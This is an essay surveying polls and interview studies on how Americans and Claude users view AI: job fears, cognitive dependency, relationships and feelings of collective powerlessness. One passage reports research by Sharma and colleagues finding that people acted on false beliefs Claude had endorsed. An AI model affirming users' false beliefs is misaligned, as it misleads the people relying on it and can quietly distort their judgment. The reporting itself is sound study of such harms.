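Americans have become more worried about AI. In a June 2026 poll of 3,488 adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55%. Across all ages, 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

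Many people also expect AI to weaken human abilities. In an earlier Pew survey, from June 2025, 53% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% said it would make them better, according to Kennedy, Yam and colleagues. In the same survey, 50% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 5% expected it to make them better, according to Futurism.

Far fewer people report such harm in their own lives. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how using chatbots affected them. *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* reports the answers as shares of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots. For creativity, 21% said chatbots helped them and 11% said chatbots hurt them. For relationships, 6% said chatbots helped, 7% said they hurt and 35% said they did neither. So roughly one user in seven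 thought chatbots had damaged their relationships, although half the public had expected AI to damage people's relationships in general.

People may be exaggerating the danger to others because they have read alarming stories. One question was also about AI's effects in the future, and the other was about chatbots now. But both answers could be accurate. A woman who never uses a chatbot can still see less of her friends because they use one, and her answers about her own use wouldn't show that.

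The gap was smaller when respondents to the same poll considered the next 20 years. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 31% expected it to be bad for them personally.

### Users and the public

The largest study of users comes from Anthropic. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked the questions and sorted the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope was to do better work, the main wish of 19%. Another 11% mainly wanted free time, often for their families. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks, which is what defenders of the care reply hope for. But a French freelancer said that he had no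 more rest than before and only had to run faster.

When the interviewer asked what could go wrong, 22% mentioned a loss of autonomy or agency, about as many as mentioned jobs. A loss of mental abilities worried 16%, and dependency, loneliness or other harm to well-being worried 11%. Only 12% mentioned a loss of meaning or creativity, a category that includes both people who asked what humans would be for and writers who felt their skill had lost its value. The share who find life less meaningful could be higher in an AI-centred future, because most of those interviewed probably still had work to do and people who relied on them.

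The same people often had both hopes and worries about AI. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One South Korean user lost a friend after talking to Claude instead of the friend during a difficult period in their friendship.

To hear from people who don't use AI, Anthropic (2026) also commissioned the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that YouGov carried out in late 2025. In it, 56% were worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that people would become unable to think for themselves. The gap between this figure and the 16% of Claude users doesn't show that using AI is reassuring, because the two were measured differently. The survey showed people a list of 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried, whereas the interviewer let people bring up their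 own concerns, and people will agree with many more worries than they would think to mention.

Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 46% were worried about cognitive dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. Using AI may have reduced their worry, or less worried people may have been quicker to start. Pew found that adults under 30 stand out for using AI but are also more likely than older adults to expect it to harm them, which counts against the idea that use simply reassures people.

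Users and the public agree most closely about relationships. Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* reports that 53% of Americans who use AI daily thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 12% thought it would make them better. Daily users are a little more hopeful than the public in Pew's survey but just as likely to expect harm, so unfamiliarity with AI alone can hardly explain their fears.

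### Personal gains and collective helplessness

Beacock and colleagues found that people who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt more able to influence government, the labour market or AI itself. American surveys suggest that this sense of helplessness is widespread. In the Public Record survey, 71% wanted the government to have a role in developing and regulating AI, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

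Heavy users also seem unwilling to leave decisions about AI to companies. About 6% of Americans in the Public Record survey used AI daily both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other respondents did and were less keen to slow development, but 74% wanted the government involved.

Some personal gains come from getting ahead of other people, which may partly explain how so many people could gain agency individually while feeling that they have none collectively. Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, believed that male colleagues took her more seriously and her pay rose because AI had improved her emails and preparation for meetings. If every colleague wrote equally good emails, she might lose the advantage and still have to use AI to keep up. The theory of gradual disempowerment describes firms and governments in a similar position.

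But not all the gains are like this. Koh's knowledge of autism would be just as useful if every other parent had it, and a thousand parents who could question clinicians might together improve the service. People could also use AI to organise, although Beacock and colleagues saw little sign that their participants felt it gave them collective power.

These surveys also measure how much say people feel they have over AI, which can differ from how much they actually have. They didn't cover how much say people thought they had over earlier technologies, such as television or the smartphone, so they can't show that AI has reduced anyone's collective agency. Feeling powerless could still do harm, because someone who believes that AI is "just going to happen" has little reason to join the unions and protests that Jedlička expects to hold it back.

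### Losses that people may not notice

The Public Record survey also asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that dependency is so far mostly a fear about the future. That is fair for the worried group, but the result is less reassuring about the others. They may be right not to worry, though people who had become unable to think for themselves might give the same answers.

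Sharma and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Most of the people who acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed kept believing them. The researchers found no case in which Claude had actually distorted someone's values, but this offers almost no reassurance, because they could have detected one only if the person had recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. They compare people who don't recognise such harm to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it years later.

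Other people may notice a decline before the person affected does. In Anthropic's interviews, 17% of users discussed cognitive atrophy, and about half of those had seen it first-hand, in themselves or others. Teachers and academics were two and a half to three times as likely as the average user to have seen it, presumably because they can compare the work students hand in with how those students do in exams. Almost no tradespeople had seen it, though many had learned something from AI. This fits the experiments in which people who used AI to understand a task kept more of their ability than people who used it just to finish the task.

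People can also imagine losses. Travis may have been as good at sums as he was at 20, and uneasy only because he had read about cognitive atrophy. Repeated tests without AI, like those Fan proposes, could settle whether his arithmetic had got worse. They would be less useful for finding out whether the old man's daughter had become less attentive to him, which he might be able to judge better than she can.

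Loss of influence is even harder for the people affected to recognise. A resident whose town has handed its planning to AI agents may notice only that the buses run on time. If asked in a survey whether she had a say in local decisions, she might answer yes just because she votes.

Surveys that repeat the same questions every year, as Pew's do, can track changes in how people feel, but each new generation will judge its life by what it grew up with. For example, a woman who has always let AI write her difficult letters can't say whether she has become worse at writing them.
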